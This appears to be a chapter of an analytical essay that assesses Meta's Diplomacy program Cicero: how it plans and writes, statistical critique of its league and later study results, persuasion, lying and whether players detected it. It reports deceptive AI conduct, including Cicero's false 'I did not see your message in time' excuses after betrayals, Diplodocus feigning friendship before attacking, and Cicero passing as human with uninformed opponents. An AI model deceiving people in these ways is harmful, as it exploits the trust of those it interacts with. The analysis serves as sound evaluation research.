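The professionals also had to look for weaknesses alone, because they did not know who the other participants were and had agreed not to talk about the experiment. If Pluribus had been available to the public, players could have studied it for months and compared notes. The match shows that strong players who knew about the machine did not beat it in the time they had. That is a more demanding test than blind play, but a much less thorough one than a search for Pluribus's worst weakness.

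## Cicero's forty games against players who were not told

Unlike Pluribus, Cicero depended on other players' help, and nobody had told its 82 opponents that they were playing against an AI. It played forty games in an online league with five-minute turns, from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share.

Cicero's average score is good evidence that it played better than most of its opponents, but weaker evidence for the more specific claims about its rank in the league and its skill as a negotiator.

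### How Cicero plans and writes

Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, describes the program's work in four steps. Cicero predicts what every player will do, improves those predictions by planning, writes several possible messages that fit the plan, and filters out the bad ones. It replans throughout the conversation and submits the orders from its latest plan when the turn ends.

The first predictions come from a model that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on games from webDiplomacy. Their dataset had 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained messages. The model uses the board and the conversation so far to estimate how likely a person is to submit each possible set of orders.

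A program that relied on imitation alone would be easy to fool. In one test position, the model put the chance that England would ship an army to Norway at 94%. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model raised the chance of the Belgium move to 85%. In human games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the message and the move tended to appear together in the training data.

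Planning is meant to remove this weakness. An algorithm called piKL looks for a policy $\pi_i$ for each player $i$, which gives a probability to every set of orders that the player might submit. It assumes that the player wants to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the share of the final score that the player can expect if the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$. The imitation model's prediction is $\tau_i$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. The formula favors a good result but penalizes playing unlike a person, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

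Suppose people choose order A nine times as often as order B, but B is worth five percentage points more of the score. piKL raises the chance of B from 10% to 23% if $\lambda$ is 0.05, and to 94% if $\lambda$ is 0.01. A false "thank you" can therefore shift the prediction between two reasonable moves, but is much less able to make a terrible move look likely.

Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players, because each conversation is private. It then picks the orders that should do best against the six predictions, with a much smaller penalty for unusual play. At the setting Bakhtin and colleagues give, Cicero will prefer an order that people would play a hundred times less often than another if it is worth at least about 1.4 points more. Planning made a large difference in simulated games, where a program that only imitated people averaged 4.5% against six copies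 of Cicero.

The plan also controls what Cicero writes. Its language model produces each message to fit two sets of orders, called intents. The first is the set Cicero currently plans to submit. The second is the set for the recipient that would help Cicero most, chosen from orders the person might plausibly play. To train the language model to match messages to orders, the team used another model to infer which orders each message in the human games implied.

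To judge how much the intents helped, two expert players, both co-authors, rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. They rated 37% of the messages with intents as notably good by the standard of an average person, compared with 21% of those from a version that saw only the conversation. Messages with intents can also be persuasive. In a test game against a co-author, Cicero was playing France and wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey also wanted. It suggested Serbia and Rome as alternatives. When Turkey called them impossible targets, Cicero listed the moves that would take Rome, and Turkey gave in.

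Cicero bases its messages on its actual plan, so they are mostly honest when it sends them. But a later message from another player can change the plan, and Cicero's final orders may then break a promise.

Sixteen classifiers, trained to recognise nonsense, blocked 53% of the messages that Cicero's language model drafted during the league's games. Another filter removed messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, and a third removed some that would have hurt its position, for example by telling a neighbour about an attack. About 130 messages a game passed the filters, and some of them were still bad. In another test game, for example, Cicero suggested that Italy move to Venice and then objected to the move.

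### How the league worked

The forty games were "blitz" games, in which players had five minutes to negotiate before each set of orders. Hood (2022) gives fifteen minutes as the normal period in *Diplostrats Features New WebDip Interface*, a short notice about a five-minute game played by Markus Zijlstra, who later co-authored the Cicero paper. Each game ended with the year 1908, so it had at most sixteen rounds of negotiation, and players could finish within two hours.

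Each game had six human players, so the league had 240 human seats, and the player list that Bakhtin and colleagues published accounts for all of them. Of the 82 people listed, 37 played with Cicero once and 45 more than once. Two played with it eleven times, always with usernames hidden.

### What an average of 25.8% means

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero scored more than double the 12.4% average of its opponents. As the seven scores add up to 100%, the 12.4% follows from Cicero's own score and contains no extra information:

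$$\frac{100 - 25.8}{6} = 12.4\%$$

Every point that Cicero gains therefore also lowers the average it is compared with. Any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of the others, which is then below 12.5%. Cicero averaged 25.83% before rounding. Over forty games, that put it a total of 33 percentage points above the threshold, which is a third of the score available in a single game. With one worse result, the paper's abstract might not have been able to say "double".

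The fairer yardstick is the equal share of 14.3%, and Cicero got 1.8 times that.

Forty games is a small sample in a game where one betrayal can ruin a strong position. The paper gives no margin of error for the 25.8%, but the supplement allows a rough estimate. In 280 simulated games against imitation agents, Cicero's average had a margin of ±1.7 points. If this is a standard error, as seems likely from its size, the standard error for forty games would be $\sqrt{280/40}$ times as large, or about 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 17% to 35%.

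The real interval may be narrower. The scores of the 37 people who played Cicero once have a standard deviation of about 16 points, which would imply a standard error of 2.5 points over forty games. But most of these people scored low, and low scores have less room to vary, so a standard error of 4.5 points is the safer estimate.

Even with the wider interval, Cicero's average is about 2.6 standard errors above an equal share. Pluribus finished 1.9 standard errors above break-even after a correction for luck that nobody applied to Cicero's games. Cicero was very probably better than its average opponent. In a longer series, the chance that its score would stay above double theirs is close to even, because its 25.83% average is so near 25%, the score that would be exactly double.

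### Cicero's place in the rankings

Cicero ranked tenth of the 83 players by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played with it only once, and their scores ranged from 35% to 49%.

A single game is very little evidence of a player's skill. Someone has to finish with the most centres, even if all seven players are equally good. Among 37 people with one game each, we should expect about five to finish first by chance alone, so it would be surprising if none of them had scored above Cicero's forty-game average. Similarly, thirteen of the 37 scored zero, but one game each is not enough to show that they were all hopeless at Diplomacy.

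The team therefore ranked Cicero among people with more games. It came second of the 19 players with at least five games, and in the top 10% of those with more than one. Both statements match the published list, but the percentage moves a little with the cut-off:

| Minimum number of games | Players, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
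| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 3rd | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

Cicero did well under every cut-off, so setting the minimum at two games is not very misleading. The exact ranks are less reliable than they look because the people in the table played few games. The person above Cicero in the last row averaged 35.1% over eleven games. If scores vary as much as they did in the simulated games, that average has a standard error of almost nine points, about as large as their lead over Cicero. The next person below Cicero averaged 24.5% over six games, which is even less certain, so these games can't show which of the three was the best player.

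The ranking is also slightly unfair to the people in it. It counts only games with Cicero, so every person had Cicero as an opponent, while Cicero never played against itself. The average person got 12.4% in these games and would have got 14.3% in games with only people from this pool. If we crudely correct for this by adding the 1.9-point difference to every person's average, the person on 24.5% passes Cicero, which drops to third of 19. Among those with at least two games, Cicero drops from fourth to fifth of 46, just outside the top 10%.

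Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games and was ranked by the average of their best three scores, which favors people who play more games. For example, someone who scored 45%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% would average 18% across all six games but 32% across the best three. Only six participants played five or more games, so most had few chances to replace a bad result. The win is consistent with Cicero's strong average, but it is weak evidence on its own.

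### Coordination with the other players

Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the original study leaves unclear how much of Cicero's success came from language and how much from strategy. Cicero could have reached its 25.8% score by negotiating very well, or by moving its units so well that ordinary negotiation was enough.

One useful clue in the league games is how often players managed to support each other's moves. French support for a German army's move into Burgundy is wasted if Germany orders something else, so both players must have the same move in mind. Bakhtin and colleagues called a support for another player's move "coordinated" if that player actually made the move.

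They compared Cicero's real orders with those it would have submitted at the start of each turn, before that turn's conversations, and with orders from Diplodocus, the program for silent Diplomacy, which ignores messages. The last row below covers the people in the same games.

| Whose orders | Supports given to other players' moves, per game | Coordinated supports given or received, per game | Supports that changed the outcome, per game |
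|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 4.075 | 2.600 | 1.475 |
| Cicero before the turn's talk | 3.550 | 2.075 | 1.100 |
| Diplodocus | 3.625 | 1.575 | 0.975 |
| Human players | 4.800 | 3.514 | 1.721 |

Talking helped Cicero coordinate. Over forty games, the orders it actually gave produced 104 coordinated supports, while the orders it had planned before each turn's conversation would have produced 83. The full effect of conversation may be larger than this 25% increase, because the earlier plans already reflected what players had written in previous turns.

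However, the increase does not show that Cicero was persuasive. Cicero could gain a coordinated support by talking a neighbour into a move, but it could also do so by changing its own orders to fit a move the neighbour had already chosen, which is also a useful skill in Diplomacy but is not persuasion.

People made more coordinated supports than Cicero did, 3.5 a game compared with 2.6. If anything, the comparison favours Cicero, because a player with more centres has more units that can give or receive support, and Cicero's higher scores suggest that it usually had more units than the average opponent.

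These figures do not fit well with the claim in Meta AI's announcement that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". That may have happened in particular games, but on this measure people worked more successfully with each other than with Cicero.

Cicero outscored people who coordinated better than it did, so better coordination cannot explain its lead. Better tactics are the most likely explanation, because the program could compare many possible orders each turn and estimate how the game would go after each. It almost certainly needed conversation too. In simulated games against imitation agents, its score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages, although those agents were unusually easy to win over with frequent messages. The league average measures planning and negotiation together, so a program could raise it a great deal without getting better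 at dealing with people.

### What five-minute turns change

All these results come from fast games, and it is not obvious whom the speed favoured.

The five-minute limit favoured Cicero in some ways. A person holding six private conversations in that time has an average of fifty seconds for each, including reading, typing and deciding on orders. Bakhtin and colleagues ran each of Cicero's conversations on its own machine and used a seventh machine to update its orders. Cicero could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds, however many people were writing to it.

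This probably mattered, because strong players write a lot. In the webDiplomacy data, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. A program that copied the average player would have written too little, so the team made Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years, and later whenever its plan involved helping another player or attacking a common enemy with them. A person could easily do the same with a day for each turn, but would struggle to do it in five minutes.

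The short turns also forced the team to take shortcuts. Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, so in a busy turn new messages could have kept interrupting it before it sent one. To prevent this, the team had each machine handle the conversation with one player and restart its work only when that player wrote. A message to France could therefore miss an offer Germany had just made. Cicero also reused one plan for several messages when no new ones had come in.

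Bakhtin and colleagues expect that longer negotiation periods would make the game harder for a program like Cicero, because people would negotiate in more detail. This seems right. Cicero evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders, not by how they might affect a relationship later in the game. It also had limited control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain its reasons. A person with an hour to negotiate can press an ally on all of these, but in a five-minute turn people often have time to read only a short answer that names the right moves.

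The fixed end date may have helped Cicero in a similar way. Nobody can punish a betrayal once the players have submitted their last orders of 1908. A program that does not plan for long relationships is at less of a disadvantage in a game that ends after eight game years than in one that runs until somebody wins.

The paper's title, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, mentions none of these conditions. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary on the result, more carefully describes it as human level in anonymous online "blitz 5-minute-turn" games.

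### Who the opponents were

Unlike the professionals who faced Pluribus, Cicero's opponents were whoever joined the league's games. The team did not report their ratings, so the top 10% of this league could correspond to almost any rank among Diplomacy players. People who enjoy fast games may also differ from those who prefer to negotiate for days, and the second group would better test Cicero's conversation.

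The published list does show how the people who played often compared with those who played rarely:

| Games with Cicero | People | Seats | Average score per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 10.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 27 | 74 | 9.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |

As a group, the 18 regulars got slightly more than an equal share even though Cicero was in every game. The occasional players, who filled 111 of the 240 seats, averaged 10.0%. Cicero's whole gain over an equal share therefore corresponds to the amount by which the occasional players fell short of one.

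Cicero would therefore probably have scored lower in a league made up only of regulars, but this is uncertain. One person, the leader with 35.1% over eleven games, raises the regulars' average a good deal, and the other 17 averaged 12.5%. People who do well in their first games may also be more likely to come back, so some of the regulars' advantage may be early luck rather than skill.

A league's mix of opponents affects scores more in Diplomacy than in a two-player game. Nearby players who are ready can take the centres that weak players lose. A program that is quick to exploit mistakes can average well above 14.3% at a table with two or three beginners, even if a strong player would do just as well in the same seat. Experts make fewer mistakes, so at a table of seven experts a player has to gain more of its territory through alliances, where Cicero was weaker than the people it played.

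## Cicero against players who had been told

The league games did not show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation and how much from good moves. To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games and told the human players beforehand that a machine was playing. Cicero won 20 of the games, although it was only about half as good as the human players at persuading others to make a move.

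### Who played and what they had to do

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Across the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled 99, with two to four people in each game. Games usually ended after fourteen movement turns. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league.

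They also had more to do than in an ordinary game. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They guessed whether each opposing power was a person or a machine.

### Winning with most of the seats

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games (83%), but copies of it held 59% of the seats. If every seat had the same chance of winning, Cicero would win about 14 of the 24 games, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. Cicero was therefore very probably better than the people it played, but by less than its win rate suggests. It won from 20% of its seats, compared with at most 6% for people.

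Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did, averaging 6.0 to their 3.3 over the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria, where people averaged 1.0 and Cicero 7.9, and almost disappeared for Italy, at 3.9 and 4.1. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up better when a power needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, but that is hard to establish from about ten human seats per power, and only five for England. The allocation of powers probably didn't hurt people overall, because they played France, the strongest power in the researchers' simulations, fourteen times.

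These results are hard to compare with Cicero's 25.8% in the league. Four copies of Cicero cannot all do very well, because they take centres from one another. The people had a handicap too, because with only one to three other humans on the board, a player who wanted a human ally might not have had one within reach.

### How the researchers measured persuasion

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany goes to Sweden. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as successful persuasion. In their notation, player $i$ persuades player $j$ to make a move $a$ if $i$ suggested it and

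$$a \in A^{j}_{\text{final}} \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin A^{j}_{\text{intent}}$$

Here $A^{j}_{\text{intent}}$ is the set of orders that $j$ planned before the conversation and $A^{j}_{\text{final}}$ is the set that $j$ submitted. For the planned orders, the researchers used the plans that human players had entered and the intents from which Cicero generates its messages.

This definition sometimes credits the wrong player. England would still get the credit if Russia had also urged Germany to take Sweden, or if Germany had thought of it alone. But that can happen whether a person or a program is playing England.

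A broken commitment is a move that a player promises or agrees to make but doesn't make. The player may have lied, changed plans or made a mistake.

To find suggestions and promises in more than 27,000 messages, the team trained a parser on 8,878 hand-annotated utterances. The parser converts English into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom. It scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human annotations, so it made many mistakes.

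The team then checked the detectors built on this parser against expert judgement. Precision is the share of detected cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. For persuasion, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.72. For broken commitments, recall was 0.71, but precision was only 0.51. In a sample of 4,792 messages, the detector flagged 39 broken commitments. Experts confirmed 20 of them, and the detector missed another 8.

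Both detectors cover only specific moves. In one game, a human playing Italy told Cicero, which was playing Turkey, that they could work together, then betrayed it. The detector missed this because Italy had promised an alliance, not a particular order.

The table shows these results beside the lies people reported telling. Its last column gives the number of lies per message sent to each type of recipient.

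| Sender and recipient | Messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Messages the sender marked as lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.76% | Not recorded |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.57% | Not recorded |

People followed a suggestion from another person about twice as often as one from Cicero. Around 8% of messages contained an attempt at persuasion, so the two rates are based on roughly 180 attempts by people and 560 by Cicero. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though all the attempts come from the same 24 games.

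Cicero partly made up for this by writing more. Each copy sent about 205 messages per game, compared with 107 for each person. By a rough calculation from these figures, Cicero persuaded each human player about 0.22 times per game, while a human did so about 0.27 times. Cicero was much less persuasive per message, but the difference over a whole game was small.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable because about half of the detected cases are false alarms. If false alarms were equally common for everyone, people would still have broken more commitments than Cicero. But the parser has trouble with short replies such as "Sure" and with conditional promises, and people may write more of these than Cicero does.

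Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, was harsher about Cicero's messages in an interview for the University of Southern California. "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," he told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, adding that the messages did not reflect what Cicero was doing. This is hard to reconcile with the study's measurements, in which Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. Cicero may have written a lot of nonsense that promised no particular move, which the detector would not have counted.

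### Whether Cicero won by strategy or by talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy. Part of their evidence is a separate experiment in which copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. They wrote normally in 60 games, only their messages about game actions got through in another 60, and they sent random messages from old games in the last 60.

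The power a copy played affected its result far more than the kind of message did. A copy playing France finished with 2.8 more centres than one playing Russia. Messages limited to game actions, the most successful kind, added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages. The researchers therefore describe the effect of the power as 14 times larger.

That ratio is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of messages runs from −0.5 to 0.9 centres. If the true effect were 0.9 centres, almost a fifth of what an average player holds, the ratio would be about 3.

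A bigger problem is that all the listeners were copies of Cicero, which seldom followed anyone's suggestions. In the developers' own simulations against imitation agents, Cicero scored less than half as much when it sent no messages, but those agents were too easy to persuade. Since copies of Cicero may be too hard to persuade, neither experiment can measure how much Cicero's messages help it against people.

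The obvious test would be to restrict Cicero's messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which Cicero could communicate little more than intended moves, but their paper has no results from those games.

The same group came closer to such a test in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), which used Cicero as an adviser in twelve games with 41 players. Each turn, they randomly gave each player Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. This separates Cicero's moves from its words, because a person always makes the final decision.

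Players gained slightly more centres with suggested moves than with no advice, and did best with both suggested moves and messages. Suggested messages alone seemed to make them do worse. This fits the view that Cicero's strength lies in its moves, but the differences were small, with a coefficient of only about −0.05 for having no advice. Players also ignored most suggestions. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what would happen if somebody sent Cicero's messages.

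Cicero also played in these games and won eight of the twelve. If the 41 people took one seat each, Cicero had 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games by chance. Its eight wins therefore add little to the evidence that it plays better than people.

Some evidence suggests that talk helps people in Diplomacy. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games on webDiplomacy, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used each tactic tended to gain more centres that year, but the correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, and even the highest accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The cause may also run the other way, because a player who is gaining ground has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want good relations.

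A cleaner way to measure persuasion is to start every trial from the same position and change only how one player argues. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which every other power starts as Turkey's enemy and Turkey has one round of negotiation to improve relations. A language model plays Turkey and tries six approaches, including reasoning, apologising and lying, in 20 trials each. But the other powers are also language models, so the experiment has the same limitation as Cicero's games against itself.

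The best evidence that Cicero's messages did help it with people is an anecdote from Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned a move that another player would resent, it often stopped writing to that player, because its filter had rejected every honest message as harmful to its position. On the next turn, it often apologised and claimed that it had not seen the player's message in time. According to Zijlstra, players often accepted this and kept working with Cicero, which had meanwhile gained a better position. The trick worked less well if Cicero repeated it with the same player.

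Zijlstra helped build the program and does not say how often this happened. But if he is right, Cicero's messages could save an alliance without persuading anyone to make a particular move, so the persuasion detector would miss their effect. The broken-commitment detector would miss the deception too, because a false excuse about the last turn contains no promise about the next one. A person can also use such an excuse more easily than a known machine can, so it might work better on unaware opponents.

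Zijlstra also describes a game of silent Diplomacy in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, playing Italy, took one of his home centres. Diplodocus then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he read as an offer of friendship. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. A program can therefore gain and exploit someone's trust without sending messages, so success through moves can still be partly social.

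This matters for the construct validity of the league score, which is whether it measures the skill it is said to measure. Construct validity is weak if that skill is negotiating in English, because Cicero can beat people while persuading them less often than they persuade each other. It is stronger if the skill is social-strategic competence as a whole, which also includes predicting what people will do, as Cicero does when it plans. These games and the league's coordination figures both suggest that Cicero won mainly through better moves and talked well enough to get the cooperation those moves needed.

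### How well players identified Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues write that people can "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify Cicero. Their evidence is the rise in the F-score of the players' guesses from 0.58 to 0.81 over the course of a game. This score combines precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the aim is to find machines, precision $P$ is the share of a player's accusations that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the machines that the player accuses.

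An F-score of 0.81 is close to what a player would get by calling every opponent a machine, because most opponents in these games were machines. In a game with three people, each of them faced four copies of Cicero and two humans, so this strategy has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F-score of 0.80. It scores 0.91 in a game with two people and 0.67 in a game with four. Its average over all 69 human seats would be between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many games had two, three or four people.

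Players at the end of the game therefore did no better on this measure than someone who accused everybody. Their early score is no more impressive, since tossing a coin for each opponent in a game with three people would give an F-score of about 0.57.

The players were not necessarily guessing. Someone who found three of the four copies of Cicero and accused neither human would score 0.86, only slightly more than someone who accused everyone, despite being much better at telling Cicero from humans. The F-score cannot show which of these the players resembled. Its rise during the game could mean that they learned to recognise Cicero, or that they became more willing to call any opponent a machine.

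The same doubt applies to the difference between newcomers, who reached 0.77 by the end, and players who had met Cicero before, who scored higher. The researchers told players that there was a computer in the game. A newcomer might have expected only one, while a returning player had reason to expect several.

All of this assumes that the researchers scored players on finding machines. Their description of returning players as better at identifying others "as Cicero" suggests that they did, but they do not define the positive class or say how they averaged the scores. If they scored players on finding humans, a player who accused everyone would score 0, a player who called everyone human would score about 0.5, and 0.81 would be a good result. Separate figures for precision and recall would show which method they used.

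The players were not especially confident. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed. They thought they noticed some difference between human and AI behavior, with 45% agreeing that human players communicated transparently and only 17% agreeing that AI players did.

### Lies to Cicero and to people

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. This makes people look about six times as likely to lie to Cicero as to a human. But they also sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, because it held most of the seats. The fairer comparison divides each number by the messages sent to that type of recipient:

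$$\frac{273}{5151} = 5.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{45}{2276} = 2.0\%$$

By this measure, people lied to Cicero 2.7 times as often. (The published message counts for the two recipients add up to 7,427, slightly more than the published total, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

The difference is still large, and it is better evidence than the F-score that players treated Cicero differently from human opponents. Either the players often knew which opponents were machines, or something else about Cicero, such as its stronger position on the board, gave them more reason to lie to it.

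Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges, but they do not report asking the players about this. The 5.3% may not show that people feel free to deceive machines, because people lie to each other at a similar rate. A later paper, *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that in twelve earlier games with only human players, people marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%.

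People therefore lied to Cicero about as often as they lied to each other in ordinary games. They lied unusually rarely to the few other humans when machines held most of the seats. They may have felt some loyalty to each other, or wanted to keep the only partners who seemed to understand them. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study asked players to mark a slightly wider range of deception, which should, if anything, have raised its rates.

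Lee writes that people lied more to Cicero "once they recognized it as an AI", but the published figures don't establish this. The lies are broken down by recipient, not by what the sender believed at the time. To support the claim, the researchers would have to compare the lies a player told an opponent before and after guessing that it was a machine.

Players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions about each other were not very accurate. Of the 162 human messages they suspected, only five were lies according to the sender, and picking 162 at random would have caught about three.

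The senders' own labels are also imperfect. Experts who checked 1,611 messages sent by people agreed with only 3 of the 75 that the senders had marked as lies, and found 13 lies that the senders had not marked. Some senders of these unmarked lies probably meant what they wrote and changed their minds before submitting orders.

### Why the study cannot isolate the effect of disclosure

Differences between the league and the 2024 games cannot be attributed solely to telling the 2024 players about the machine, because too much else changed. In the league, one copy of Cicero faced six people, while in 2024 three to five copies faced two to four. The 2024 players were paid recruits from forums, not a league's usual players, and they had twice as long to negotiate. They also had to consider whether every message was a lie, which may have made them more suspicious of everyone.

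Wongkamjan and colleagues ran no games with uninformed players. They infer from the identification scores that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs may exist. The scores are imperfect evidence that players recognized Cicero, but stronger evidence would still not show that knowing made the difference, because there were no uninformed players for comparison.

The same problem affects their finding on persuasion. People may have followed Cicero's suggestions less often because the suggestions were worse, or because they thought a machine was making them. Experiments with other games have shown that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. But believing that Cicero was a machine is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because players in the league, whom nobody had told about Cicero, also coordinated their moves with each other more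 often than with Cicero.

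## Whether opponents notice the machine

In Cicero's forty league games, the only recorded suspicion came from one player, who remarked after a game that an account might be a bot. The remark did not lead anyone else in the league to identify Cicero, and Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the program "passed as a human player" with 82 different people.

The evidence suggests only that few of the 82 people were sure they had met a machine, and nobody knows how many wondered whether they had.

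### What the players' silence shows

Nobody asked the players during the games whether they suspected anything, so the team could count only the suspicions that people volunteered. It found one such remark about Cicero, which is consistent with very different numbers of suspicious players. If a quarter of the 82 people wondered about Cicero at some point, and one in twenty of those would say so unprompted, we would expect about one remark. We would expect the same if only two people had wondered and each had an even chance of saying so.

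A player who suspects that an ally is a machine has good reasons to keep quiet. A mistaken accusation insults someone whose support the player needs. The player may also prefer to exploit a correct suspicion, like the players of silent Diplomacy who tried to find the program so they could attack it.

A player who was sure that France was a program could have used that to persuade Germany to join an attack, so an accusation would most likely have been made in a private conversation between two people. The paper says that "no in-game messages" showed such a belief, but not whether the team could read the conversations that Cicero was not part of. The absence of such messages is fairly good evidence that nobody was confident they faced a program if the team could read those conversations, but much weaker evidence if it couldn't.

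The players also had little evidence to judge from. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the forty games, or about 22 to each opponent per game. Two people each played with it eleven times and received perhaps 240 messages, which might have been enough to recognise a writer's habits. But the site hid usernames during play, so these two could not tell which messages from different games came from the same player.

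### What players said afterwards

Claes de Graaff, a chemist in the Netherlands, had played Diplomacy online and in person for nearly ten years when he finished fifth in the tournament that Cicero won under the name Franz Broseph. According to *How smart are the robots getting?* (Metz, 2023), Broseph seemed to him like any other player. De Graaff learned several weeks later that Broseph was a machine. "I was flabbergasted," he says in the NZ Herald's version of the article.

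De Graaff's reaction is good evidence that an experienced player could fail to notice the machine. It doesn't show how common that reaction was, and a reporter has an obvious reason to choose a player who was astonished.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by the account MetaAI_Official, another opponent claimed to have beaten Cicero twice and lost to it once, but did not say whether they had suspected it was a machine. They described the league as "a very new very niche variant" with a wide range of skill. If so, many players would have had little idea of how people normally write in a five-minute game, which would have made an odd message harder to notice.

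The team could easily have gotten a better record by asking each person about their opponents after their last game but before the reveal. The question could not have affected that person's play by then, and they would not yet have known the right answer.

### Why mistakes did not expose Cicero

Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or wrote messages that made no sense given the current board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these mistakes raised no further suspicion because players were short of time and people occasionally make similar mistakes.

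Figures in the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues suggest how many mistakes an opponent would have seen. The team tuned its nonsense filters on 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had labelled as nonsense. The chosen settings caught 90.2% of the nonsense and blocked 63% of all messages. That left about 34 nonsensical messages among the 533 that got through, or 6%.

At that rate, each opponent would have received one or two nonsensical messages in an average game. This estimate is rough, because the league's messages may have differed from the tuning set, and other filters removed some of the messages that passed this one. But most opponents probably saw at least one strange message during the league and thought little of it.

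Time pressure may explain why the players overlooked the mistakes, but nobody has tested that by giving uninformed players longer turns. They may also have missed them because they weren't expecting a machine, and researchers could work out how much difference that would make.

### How prior suspicion changes detection

Imagine a message that a machine is five times as likely to write as a person. How suspicious it should make the reader depends on how suspicious they were already. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

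$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{machine})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{person})}$$

A player who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the opponent is a machine has odds of 1 to 99. The message raises those odds fivefold, to 5 to 99, or a probability of about 5%, which is hardly worth acting on.

Now suppose the testers have announced that one of the player's six opponents is a machine. The player starts with odds of 1 to 5 that any given opponent is the machine. The same message raises the odds for its sender to 5 to 5, or a 50% probability.

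| Strange messages from one opponent | Suspicion if it starts at 1% | Suspicion if it starts at one in six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| One | 5% | 50% |
| Two | 20% | 83% |
| Three | 56% | 96% |

An uninformed player needs three strange messages to become about as suspicious as an informed player is after one. The announcement therefore changes detection without any change in the machine. (The table treats each message as independent evidence, which exaggerates the effect if all three come from somebody who is simply tired.)

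The one-in-six case is realistic. A member of the Diplodocus team said in a discussion on the blog thezvi that the team had told players that one player in each game was a bot. In Cicero's league, the players' starting suspicion is unknown and probably varied with whether they had read webDiplomacy's general notice and how they had interpreted it.

Five is a generous figure for the strength of a single clue. In Human or Not, a public online game in 2023, people chatted briefly with a stranger and then guessed whether it was a person or a language model. They identified 60% of the bots but also mistook 27% of the people for bots. A verdict of "bot" was therefore only 2.2 times as likely when the stranger was a bot as when it was a person. A clue of that strength raises a player's suspicion from 1% to about 2%, or from 17% (one in six) to 31%.

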